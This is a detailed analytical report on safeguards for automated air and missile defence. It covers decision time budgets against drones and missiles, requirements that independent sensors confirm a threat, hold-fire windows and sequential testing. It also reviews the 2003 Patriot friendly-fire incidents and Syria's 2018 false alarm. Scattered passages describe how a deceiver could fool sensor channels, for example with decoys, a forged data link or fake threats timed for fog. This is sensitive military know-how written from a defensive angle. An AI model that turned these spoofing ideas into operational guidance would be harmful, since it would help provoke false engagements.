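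The attack on Kuwait's international airport on 3 June 2026 shows that slow weapons can get through a strong defence. *One minute to impact* (Harding, 2026) reports that Kuwait City is less than 90 kilometres from Iran, and that Francis Tusa, a military analyst, estimated that Kuwait may have as little as 45 seconds to respond to some attacks. But the weapon that hit the terminal, killing one person and injuring 63, was a Shahed-136 drone, one of 30 drones and missiles aimed at Kuwait that day. At 185 kilometres an hour, a drone of this type needs about half an hour to fly 90 kilometres.

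Nobody has shown that an overloaded operator let the drone through. Jeremy Binnie of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told Harding that short-range defences always have gaps and that some weapons are more likely to get through when the attacker uses more of them. A defence that has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each weapon has only about a one-in-five chance of stopping all 30, even if its operators never fall behind.

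### Recent salvos

Published figures rarely include the time between weapons' arrivals, which designers most need to know, but they do show the size of the problem. Ukraine's latest counts come from Ukrinform's *ППО знешкодила 117 зі 127 безпілотників, якими росіяни з вечора атакували Україну* (2026), UNN's *рф атакувала Україну балістикою з "Цирконами"* (2026) and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026). *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives President Zelensky's total for September. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) gives the United Arab Emirates defence ministry's figures for the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran.

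| Date | Weapons | Launched or detected | Stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December 2026 | Drones, Ukraine | 127 | 117 (92%) | Ukrinform |
| 5 December 2026 | Cruise missiles, Ukraine | 25 | 25 (100%) | UNN |
| 1 December 2026 | Cruise missiles, Ukraine | 36 | 23 (64%) | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered drones, Ukraine | 2,730 | about 55% | Fenbert |
| 28 February 2026 | Ballistic missiles, UAE | 137 | 132 (96%); five fell in the sea | Binnie |
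| 28 February 2026 | Drones, UAE | 209 | 195 (93%) | Binnie |

These are the defenders' own counts, and defenders have reasons to report success. The Ukrainian figures can include drones brought down by jamming. The share of cruise missiles that Ukraine stopped rose from 64 to 100 per cent within four days, so one night's result is weak evidence of how good a defence is. The cruise missiles also came with other weapons, including four ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones in the attack on 1 December, so some crews may have faced very short and fairly long time budgets at the same time.

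Totals for the Gulf as a whole are less useful. In June 2026 the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab states, said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). Five months later the council's secretary-general told the UN that Iran had fired more than 7,000 (Kossaify, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but they don't provide enough information to calculate an interception rate.

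### What a faster drone does to the budget

Russia's change from propeller to jet engines shows how quickly ample time to decide can shrink. The propeller-driven Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed-136, has a top speed of about 185 kilometres an hour. The jet-powered Geran-4 can reach 500 and the Geran-5 600, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Ukraine had learned to stop about 95 per cent of the slower drones, largely with small interceptor drones that cost around $2,300 each. Those interceptors fly at about 300 kilometres an hour, according to *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

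In an example with invented distances, a defender detects a drone 15 kilometres away and must hit it at least 5 kilometres away. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour needs 60 seconds to cover 5 kilometres. That leaves the defender about 135 seconds to decide against the Geran-2 and 12 seconds against the Geran-4. A 10-second approval would take up 7 per cent of the time available against the Geran-2 and 83 per cent against the Geran-4. This is consistent with the claim in bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* that the higher speed leaves the cheap defences only a few seconds to react. Aris reported that some of the newest drones may reach 750 kilometres an hour. Against one of those, the interceptor in this example would have to launch before the drone was detected.

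The interceptor's speed matters nearly as much. In August 2026 Ukraine announced that it was testing interceptors that could reach 600 kilometres an hour. One of them would need 30 seconds to fly the 5 kilometres, which raises the time available to decide against the Geran-4 from 12 seconds to 42. An air-defence missile would raise it further. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* similarly argued that jet-powered drones defeat the cheap layer of Ukraine's defence but not its missiles. A country that runs short of expensive missiles therefore has less time to decide, because it must rely on slower interceptors.

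Jet drones have quickly become common. In August they made up as much as two-thirds of some Russian attacks, though propeller drones were still more numerous overall (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). On the night of 1 December, 86 of 105 drones had jet engines (UNN, 2026, *росія атакувала Україну понад сотнею дронів*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that Ukraine was stopping at least 80 per cent of jet drones, up from about 55 per cent in September. Faster interceptors may explain some of the improvement, but F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of all the jet drones, and Drapatyi said the F-16s were short of missiles.

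A safeguard designed for the Geran-2 could therefore have become unusable within months. Designers should recalculate the time available whenever an opponent fields a faster weapon, and should know in advance which check they would drop first.

### Which safeguards fit which threats

When a supersonic missile appears at the horizon, there is time only for automatic checks that run while the radar is tracking it. Applying a rule about speed and trajectory, or a stored boundary, takes almost no time. A second sensor can also be used if it is already watching the same area. A person can choose the firing mode beforehand and may be able to stop a shot, but the defence should not depend on a person approving each shot. The same limits probably apply to short-range ballistic missiles, if Tusa's figure of 45 seconds is about right.

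A single subsonic missile leaves time for a human decision or a short wait, though perhaps not for both once the crew has done its other work. That time runs out at about eight missiles per operator, or four if each decision takes 20 seconds. Jet drones leave roughly as much time as subsonic missiles when the interceptor is fast, but can leave less than the supersonic missile when the interceptor is slow.

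Slow drones leave the most time for checks. With four minutes available, an operator can consult a second sensor, check flight plans, try to contact the aircraft by radio and still have time to decide. This time is useful because slow drones are also the threats most easily confused with light aircraft. Checking each one becomes difficult when there are many. A sensible design might require individual approval for the first 20 or so drones and group approval after that, while still requiring a separate decision for anything that might have a crew.

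Intercontinental missiles take longer to arrive, but commanders have much less than the full flight in which to decide. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) puts the whole flight at less than 30 minutes. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes, and American interceptors have to hit the warhead during the middle phase, which lasts up to 20. The formula does not fit such a curved path, but the time available is still the time until the last useful interception minus the interceptor's flight time. If, for illustration, the last useful interception came 20 minutes after launch and the interceptor needed 12 minutes to get there, commanders would have eight minutes to detect the launch, decide whether it threatened the United States and fire.

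Warning before a launch can add time that no radar could provide. Hensley and colleagues noted that signs of an impending launch allow commanders to move extra radars into place. Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian missile attack on Al-Udeid air base in June 2025, and Qatar's defence ministry gave some of the credit to precautions taken beforehand, according to Binnie's *Qatari, US air defences defeat Iranian ballistic missile attack*. With enough notice, a government can close its airspace to civilian flights, which removes one of the main dangers of automatic interception. But a provocateur can fake a warning to get weapons switched to automatic fire, so a warning should change the firing mode only for a limited time.

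None of these limits applies to a counterstrike, because a counterstrike cannot stop a weapon already in the air. A defender with 24 seconds to stop a missile need not decide in that time whom to attack in return.

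## Requiring confirmation from independent sensors

A second sensor already watching the same sky can sometimes check an alarm in a second or two, so corroboration is one of the few safeguards that can work when there is very little time. Its strictest form is dual phenomenology, in which the sensors rely on different physical effects, such as the heat of a rocket's exhaust and the echo of a radar pulse. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may resemble exhaust in an infrared satellite's data, but it does not return a radar echo.

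### Infrared detection and radar confirmation

The United States uses dual phenomenology in nuclear warning, where a false alarm could be catastrophic. US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, described its procedures in a 2011 instruction and released a censored copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) says in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that a newer version may have replaced it, but considers the basic design still relevant.

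Satellites first look for the heat of a launch. Computers and operators have to pick out the missile from aurora, solar glare and other interference (detection), then use its location and direction to judge whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies (discrimination). They notify the command centres by data link or voice. Once the missile has climbed above a warning radar's horizon, the radar can confirm it by its echo. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Senior officials can then check it against further sources, such as radar aircraft.

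A report from one sensor can still justify preparing to respond. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command, Hays (2026) suggested that a warning from the infrared satellites alone might justify waking the president. A ship could likewise turn its launcher towards a threat when one sensor detects it, but fire only when a second sensor confirms it.

The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites see the same area from different angles. This helps locate a missile, but it is not dual phenomenology, because both satellites measure heat. In what Horowitz and colleagues call the most famous near-accident involving automation, the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in 1983. The missiles did not exist, so a radar would not have detected them.

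Other rules guard against operator mistakes. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning site must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the button twice. The site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war. A site that sends a false report must cancel it immediately, and if a fault keeps producing false reports, the site can disconnect itself from the network.

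Regional commanders have less time to react because the missiles they face have shorter flights. They use what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. This tradeoff is sensible for sending people to shelters, but the same reports also support attack operations. Ground stations can send these reports directly into Link 16, a data network that weapons and commanders share. No weapon should treat such a report as confirmation for a counterstrike. A regional report also does not confirm a strategic one if both came from the same satellite, and Hayes notes that the two warning systems share satellites and a control station.

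### The value of a second sensor

Suppose a sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours it is on watch. If two such sensors make errors independently, a rule requiring both to report detects 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of attacks, so missed attacks almost double. False alarms fall by a factor of 100, to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of hours on watch.

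Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers every sensor at once, such as a fault in shared software. That cause produces a joint false alarm in 0.1 per cent of watch-hours. The sensors' other false alarms coincide in about 0.008 per cent of watch-hours (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 0.11 per cent, about eleven times the rate for an independent pair. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 0.1 per cent, because the shared cause triggers all of them.

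If three independent sensors each detect 95 per cent of attacks, a rule that requires detection by at least two of them catches 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3 per cent, of attacks. Its false-alarm rate is 0.03 per cent. It misses far fewer attacks than a rule that requires detection by both sensors in a pair, because one sensor can fail without stopping the defence.

How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how common attacks are. If there is one attack every 10,000 watch-hours, a million watch-hours contain 100 attacks. A single sensor detects 95 of them and gives about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. An independent pair detects 90 and gives about 100 false alarms, so 47 per cent of its alarms are real. If the two sensors share some causes of false alarms, the pair gives about 1,080 of them, and only 8 per cent of its alarms are real.

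The table compares four rules. Its last two columns show how many sensors an attacker must fool to make the weapon fire and how many they must block to stop it firing, assuming each sensor must be fooled or blocked separately.

| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarms, independent | False alarms, a tenth shared | Alarm is right, independent | Alarm is right, a tenth shared | Sensors to fool | Sensors to block |
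|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1% | n/a | 1% | n/a | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 90% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 47% | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 25% | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 86% | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 99% | 8% | 3 | 1 |

In a war with an attack every 100 watch-hours, one sensor's alarm would be right 49 per cent of the time, slightly more often than an independent pair's alarm in the peacetime example. Relaxing the confirmation rule in wartime can therefore be reasonable. But a provocateur would choose a time of tension, when the defenders may have relaxed it.

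Confirming an attack should require two sensors, and intelligence about rising tension should not count as one of them. During the Cold War, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and it accepted any two as grounds for high confidence. A crisis and one faulty sensor could therefore have been mistaken for a confirmed attack. Intelligence should still affect the estimate of how likely an attack is.

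Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, imagined three independent warning systems, each of which had a 95 per cent chance of reporting an attack and gave two false warnings a year. Acting on any one of them would produce six false warnings a year. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut that to one in 31 years, or one in 4,200 years if the confirming system had to meet the same standard as the first. Turner thought the two-of-three rule offered the best combination of detection, false warnings and speed.

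Turner also cautioned that different systems' errors might not be independent, and showed how counting one event twice could greatly increase a single system's false warnings. The example system made about 20 false detections an hour and issued a warning when it counted 11 within five minutes. It gave two false warnings a year if the false detections came singly, but 149 if the same number came in pairs, as might happen when two sensors picked up one natural event and the computer failed to match their reports.

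Other models traced the consequences as far as the decision to launch. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four nuclear policies, from launching on warning to waiting for impact. They proposed a way to calculate the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under each policy. After six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980, Marsh (1985) modelled the American missile-warning system in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. Later models added the chance that a false alarm would coincide with a crisis. The same method could be applied to a ship's gun, where the two errors would be firing at nothing and failing to fire at a real missile.

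### Counting the channels a deceiver must fool

Multiplying the sensors' false-alarm rates works for errors that happen by chance. A rate of 1 per cent measures how often weather, birds and faults cause false alarms, but someone who has learned to fool a sensor may succeed every time. If the same trick also works on the second sensor, that sensor will confirm each false alarm.

Protection against deliberate deception depends on how many separate channels an attacker has to fool. A channel includes everything between the sensor and the weapon. If a radar and an infrared camera send their reports over one data link, an intruder on that link can forge both, and so can malicious code in a program that processes both. A designer can look for the smallest set of components that an attacker could corrupt to produce enough matching reports. If that set is a single computer, the defence has only one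 channel, even with ten sensors.

In 1979 an error with a training tape at NORAD set off a threat assessment conference, one of the calls on which officers judge whether an attack is real. Hays notes that the conference did not escalate to the next stage, a missile attack conference. More satellites and radars would not have prevented the error, because it did not start with a sensor. Staff need to be able to question the sensor sites over a link that bypasses the computer that raised the alarm.

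Machine learning can also lead two sensors to make the same error. Engineers might train one program to recognise drones on radar and another to recognise them on camera, using recordings of the same test flights. If somebody has mislabelled light aircraft as drones in those recordings, both programs may learn the mistake and appear to confirm each other. Using separate test flights and teams for each program would help, but would cost more.

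A physical decoy can also fool two kinds of sensor at once. A cheap drone carrying a radar reflector and a burner could look like something larger to both a radar and an infrared camera. Dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor to agree, therefore protects better against electronic phantoms than against physical decoys. It doesn't help when a real missile is attributed to the wrong attacker.

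### China's practice and fused sensor data

China has built both kinds of nuclear-warning sensor, satellites and large ground radars. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The radars can then follow the missile.

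But *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably does not require both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom found that Chinese military writings stress fast reaction, and that specialists mostly propose technical ways to suppress false alarms rather than rules for checking them. They also cited a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing real attacks. This evidence is indirect, because a secret procedure need not appear in open journals, and Richter and Tom say they cannot be highly confident. They also think China has probably not automated retaliation.

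The argument about data fusion applies to any country. Fusion software combines measurements from several sensors into one judgement, often with machine learning. In a simple version, each sensor supplies a number for how many times more likely its data would be during an attack than without one. The software multiplies the initial odds of an attack by each of these numbers.

Suppose the initial odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. The infrared data are a million times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't, while the radar data are only half as likely. Multiplying these together gives odds of about 50 to 1, so the screen shows an attack with 98 per cent confidence. A rule requiring both sensors to indicate an attack would have blocked the alarm, because the radar data were evidence against one. An operator who sees only the 98 per cent cannot know that the sensors disagree. A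 skilled deceiver would try to produce this result by giving one sensor a signal that looks perfect.

Fusing sensor data can reduce the effect of noise in one sensor, keep the system working when a sensor fails, and reveal a missile that is faint on every sensor. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and Hays thinks clearer warning data could give leaders more time to confer. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cautions that faster warning may instead leave less time to interpret it.

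Saltini and colleagues expect that the US will also use AI fusion in nuclear warning, and Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Hays wants any fusion software to keep the requirement that independent sensors agree, and asks how much weight to give newer satellites that have not passed nuclear certification.

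A designer can use fusion and still require corroboration. The software can combine all the data to track the missile, while a separate program for each type of sensor assesses whether that sensor's data show an attack. The weapon fires only if at least two of those programs detect an attack. Richter and Tom list separate assessments of this kind among the signs that would suggest China uses dual phenomenology. However, the weapon may fail to fire at a real missile that is faint on every sensor, even when the combined data reveal it.

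### Second sensors for ships and batteries

A ship or an air-defence battery cannot wait for confirmation from a distant warning centre, but it may have other sensors nearby. The times below are calculated for illustration, not measured on fielded equipment.

| Second source | What it adds | Extra time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical or infrared camera | Shape or heat, which a radar phantom lacks | 1–3 seconds to turn and focus | Cloud, fog and distance |
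| Microphones | Engine noise | About 3 seconds per kilometre | Useless against supersonic missiles; wind and background noise |
| Identification transponder | A reason not to fire | Under a second, or a few seconds if an antenna must turn | Silence proves nothing; a reply can be fake |
| Neighbouring radar | A view from another position | Under a second if already tracking; 10–15 seconds for three sweeps at 5 seconds each | Same physical effect, and often the same data network |

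In clear weather, a camera is probably the best sensor for confirming a radar detection. The radar can aim the camera, which will show only empty sky if the target is an electronic phantom. A second radar provides weaker evidence because it also relies on echoes. It can still expose some deception, since a jammer that creates a phantom on one radar may create none on another, or may make it appear in a different place.

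Acoustic detection works well only against slow threats. The noise of a drone 3 kilometres away takes about 9 seconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second would arrive about 51 seconds later. A missile heard from 5 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second would arrive only 2 seconds after its sound. Microphones placed well ahead of the defended point and linked by radio avoid most of this delay.

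Because both sensors must report, the slower one determines how much time remains. In Turner's example, one system provides 20 minutes' warning and another provides 10, so improving the faster system would not add any time. In the earlier time-budget example, detecting the supersonic missile by radar at 25 kilometres left about 24 seconds. If a camera could not confirm the missile until it was 15 kilometres away, only 12 seconds would remain.

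Sometimes only one sensor can detect the threat. A missile flying just above the sea is below the horizon of most other radars, and Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's exhaust. Hayes doubts that the American warning system, built around ballistic missiles, can reliably warn of cruise missiles and drones. A radar aircraft can help detect low-flying threats if it is in the air nearby. Conversely, a camera may detect a stealthy aircraft that the radar misses.

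Turner distinguished between an "unverified" report, which another system should have confirmed but did not, and an "unverifiable" one from outside the other system's coverage. An automatic weapon could use the same distinction. If the radar reports a missile but a working camera with a clear view of that place shows nothing, the weapon should hold fire and alert its crew, because the radar report may be the result of deception. If fog blocks the camera, the weapon might fire on the radar's report alone at the last useful moment, but only to intercept something whose path and speed show that no one is aboard.

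A provocateur could wait for fog and trick the defender into wasting some interceptors. An attacker could also make a real missile hard for the camera to see, so that it resembled a phantom. The exception limits the damage from bad weather, but an opponent can exploit it, so it should never extend to counterstrikes.

A defence may also lose a source that an ally provides. *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine* (Hoffmann, 2026) describes reports from October 2026 that the United States might have stopped sharing missile warnings with Ukraine, and that ballistic missiles were reaching cities unnoticed as a result. A battery that requires two sources, one of them foreign, needs a rule for what to do if the foreign source becomes unavailable.

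### Syria's false alarm of April 2018

Early on 17 April 2018, Syrian air defences fired several missiles because of a "false alarm" about a violation of Syrian airspace, which also set off sirens, according to a Syrian military source cited hours later in DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018). State media had first reported that the defences had shot down incoming missiles. One Syrian outlet said six missiles had been aimed at the Shayrat air base in Homs and reported another strike on a base near Damascus, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The Pentagon denied any American activity in the area.

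The crews had reason to expect an attack. The United States, Britain and France had struck Syria three days earlier, and Damascus had blamed Israel for a strike on an air base the week before that, according to Gulf Times' *Syria says false alarm set off its air defences*. These strikes made a single radar's report more believable than usual, so it would have been easier to fool the crews with a fake one.

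A military commander blamed the malfunction on "a joint electronic attack" by Israel and the United States against the Syrian radar system, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Electronic attack': Syrian air defences shoot at phantom missiles after radar malfunction*. The claim is unconfirmed, and a commander might prefer blaming an attack to admitting a mistake. The reports also do not establish how much of the firing was automatic.

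The right safeguard depends on which explanation is true. If one radar malfunctioned, a second radar would probably have exposed the error. If someone had broken into the radar network, every radar on it might have shown the same false target, and the crews would have needed a camera or an observer with a separate link to check it.

The early claims of successful interceptions show why a weapon's apparent success should never count as confirmation that the threat was real. An air-defence missile can explode in midair without a target, and people below may take the flash for a hit. Someone at Shayrat could have telephoned to say that nothing had hit the base, too late to stop the interceptors but in time to inform any decision about striking back.

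## Delaying fire and setting hold-fire windows

A hold-fire window is a set period in which a weapon that is ready to fire must wait, so that evidence or a veto can arrive. Evidence such as a second sensor's report, or a telephone call to the base supposedly under attack, helps only if it arrives before the weapon fires. The wait might be two seconds for a ship's gun or an hour for artillery, and it matters a great deal who can end it early.

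### Ways to make a weapon wait

The simplest delay is a fixed wait, such as five seconds before every shot. It is easy to test, but the wait is the same whether the threat is a missile 10 seconds away or a drone four minutes away. Alternatively, the computer can wait until the latest useful launch time, which it recalculates from the time-budget formula as the threat approaches. This lets it collect the most evidence but leaves no time for another shot if the first one misses.

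With a veto window, the weapon displays its intended target and fires when the window ends unless an operator cancels. This guarantees the operator a minimum time to object, but it provides no protection if the operator is distracted or has lost the data link.

A crew can also keep launchers on standby. The radar and computer continue to track targets, but nothing can fire until somebody orders the launchers to "ready". This delay has no set length.

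Weapons-control orders instead set how much evidence a crew needs before firing. According to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*, a crew under "weapons hold" may fire only when under attack or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft fails to answer an identification signal, a crew under "weapons free" may fire immediately, while a crew under "weapons tight" must wait for confirmation that the aircraft is hostile.

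In US forces, the area air defence commander sets these orders and can delegate that power to regional commanders or further down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025). No order removes the right of self-defence. A provocateur would therefore try to trigger a battery under a "hold" order by faking a missile that seems to be heading for the battery itself.

The table shows typical arrangements, though a designer could assign these powers differently.

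| Delay | Who sets it | Who can end it early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | Designer or commander, beforehand | Whoever may change the setting | Same length for every threat |
| Latest useful launch time | Computer, within the commander's limits | An operator who orders an earlier shot | No time for a second shot |
| Veto window | Commander, beforehand | An operator who approves or cancels the shot | Silence leads to fire |
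| Standby | Battery or battalion commander | Anyone who may order launchers to ready | One order removes it |
| Weapons-control order | Area air defence commander or a delegate | The same commander or delegate | Self-defence exception |

### Deciding when the evidence is enough

Waiting is useful because each radar sweep adds evidence. During the Second World War, when American inspectors wanted to test fewer items from each batch of military supplies, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to use evidence that arrives in pieces. In his method, sequential testing, the inspector reviews the evidence after each item and stops as soon as it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch, rather than fixing the number of items beforehand.

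An air-defence computer could keep a score that starts at 1 and changes with each radar sweep. After each sweep, it would multiply the score by how many times more likely the new data are to come from a missile than from a harmless aircraft. Fusion software combines data from different sensors in much the same way. The weapon fires if the score rises above an upper limit, and the computer dismisses the alarm if the score falls below a lower limit. Between the limits, the computer waits for another sweep.

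Wald showed how to choose the limits. If *α* is the acceptable chance of firing at a harmless object and *β* the acceptable chance of dismissing a real missile, the upper limit is about (1 − *β*)/*α* and the lower about *β*/(1 − *α*). With *α* at 0.1 per cent and *β* at 5 per cent, the limits are 950 and 0.05. If each sweep of a real missile multiplies the score by 4, the score passes 950 on the fifth sweep, at 1,024. If each sweep of an aircraft divides the score by 3, it falls below 0.05 on the third. With a sweep every two seconds, the computer needs about 10 seconds to fire and 6 to dismiss the alarm. With clearer data it would decide sooner, whereas a fixed wait would last just as long.

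Wald's test can continue indefinitely, but an air defence must decide by the latest useful launch time, using the evidence it has. The break-even probability at that point is *F*/(*F* + *M*), as in the expected-loss rule. Before then, the air defence should fire if the evidence passes the test's upper limit, which should fall towards the break-even level as the deadline approaches because there is less evidence left to wait for.

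When the break-even probability is low, a provocateur can draw fire with a fake missile that stays ambiguous until the deadline. An automatic weapon should therefore fire at the deadline only to intercept something that cannot have a crew.

The calculation also assumes that each radar sweep provides new information, but the score rises even when interference makes the radar repeat the same mistake. Waiting helps most when another source can report or when the object is likely to do something that reveals what it is, as an aircraft does when it turns to land. Waiting also makes deception harder, because the deceiver has to keep a false missile on a believable path for longer.

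### Losing the second shot

If an interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time, firing once at each of 100 missiles lets 30 through on average. If the crew can fire again after each miss, and the second shot is just as likely to hit, 9 get through (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). A delay that removes the second shot therefore more than triples the number of missiles that get through.

The crew could avoid this by firing two interceptors at once, which lets through the same number of missiles, 9 out of 100. But that takes 200 interceptors, while firing the second only after a miss takes 130. Firing two at once also wastes two interceptors on each false signal.

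The next table uses the same invented interceptor and threats as the earlier time-budget example and allows five seconds to see whether the first shot missed.

| Threat | Longest wait with one shot | Longest wait that leaves a second shot |
|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile | 75 s | 66 s |
| Supersonic missile | 24 s | 10 s |
| Slow drone | 258 s | 251 s |

For the supersonic missile, the second interceptor has to launch when the missile is 3.8 kilometres away. The first interceptor has to meet the missile five seconds before that, at 8.3 kilometres. It takes 8.3 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch when the missile is almost 16 kilometres away, about 10 seconds after detection.

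In this simple model, waiting does not increase leakage until it uses up the time needed for a second shot, at which point leakage jumps from 9 to 30 per cent. A designer should end the window just before that point. A 10-second window barely leaves time for two shots at the supersonic missile, and only if the crew needs no time for anything else. The same window would leave plenty of time for two shots at the subsonic missile or the drone.

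A short wait can also save interceptors. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A short wait would probably have saved the first. The US Army had introduced a form of delay before the second was shot down.

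The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Their operating procedure was largely automatic, which the board thought suitable for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

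Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes found by the British inquiry. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the codes coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications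 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is good evidence for waiting, because the crew needed no new equipment and only had to keep watching. But the army had trained them to engage early, and if the target had been a real missile, a long delay could have let it destroy their radar.

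After this loss, commanders put the launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot crews for decades, thought the commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre marked the contact as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

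The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors' seekers found one of the F/A-18s. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

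In the official summary that the Post described, the command centre ordered the launch, an important difference from Hawley's version. Hawley's seems more likely because it explains how the launch happened and because Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gave a similar account from unnamed sources. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battery that fired, wrote that the missiles left before the crew could check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

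The origin of the false missile is also uncertain. Hawley blamed electromagnetic interference. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. If so, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, and waiting for more reports from the same group of radars might have made the crews even more confident that the missile was real.

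### A delay that one order removes

Standby failed because the order to prepare was also an order to fire. An officer would naturally give that order on hearing of an incoming missile, so a convincing false report of one was enough to end the delay. The interference in 2003 was accidental, but a provocateur could rely on the same reaction.

A safer design would separate readying a launcher from giving it permission to fire. Returning a launcher to ready could automatically switch the battery to a mode that requires an operator to approve each shot, or it could start a hold-fire window. Neither change would have to add much delay. A Patriot launcher can be ready to fire in less than nine seconds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), and the crew could check the target's speed while the launcher gets ready.

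Another battery, about 100 miles further south, had more time on 2 April. Riggs reported that its radar showed the second F/A-18 as a missile too, but its officers waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch, and the aircraft survived. The next day, the crew of the battery that had killed White saw 15 supposed missiles at once, which were probably friendly aircraft, and did not fire at any of them. The crew was right to hold fire, but they did so because they no longer trusted the system, and a crew that distrusts its system might also ignore a real missile.

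The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot fire, responded to White's death by withholding permission for any engagement, even in self-defence, so batteries had to ask for approval each time. Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, and judged that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries' earlier delay had been too easy to lift, but less than two weeks later they had one that was too hard to lift. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the new restriction was never tested against one.

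The army later stopped using the automatic mode. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the friendly-fire incidents and notes that the mode is still available. A crew under heavy attack could presumably switch it back on, so crews still need a safe procedure for doing so.

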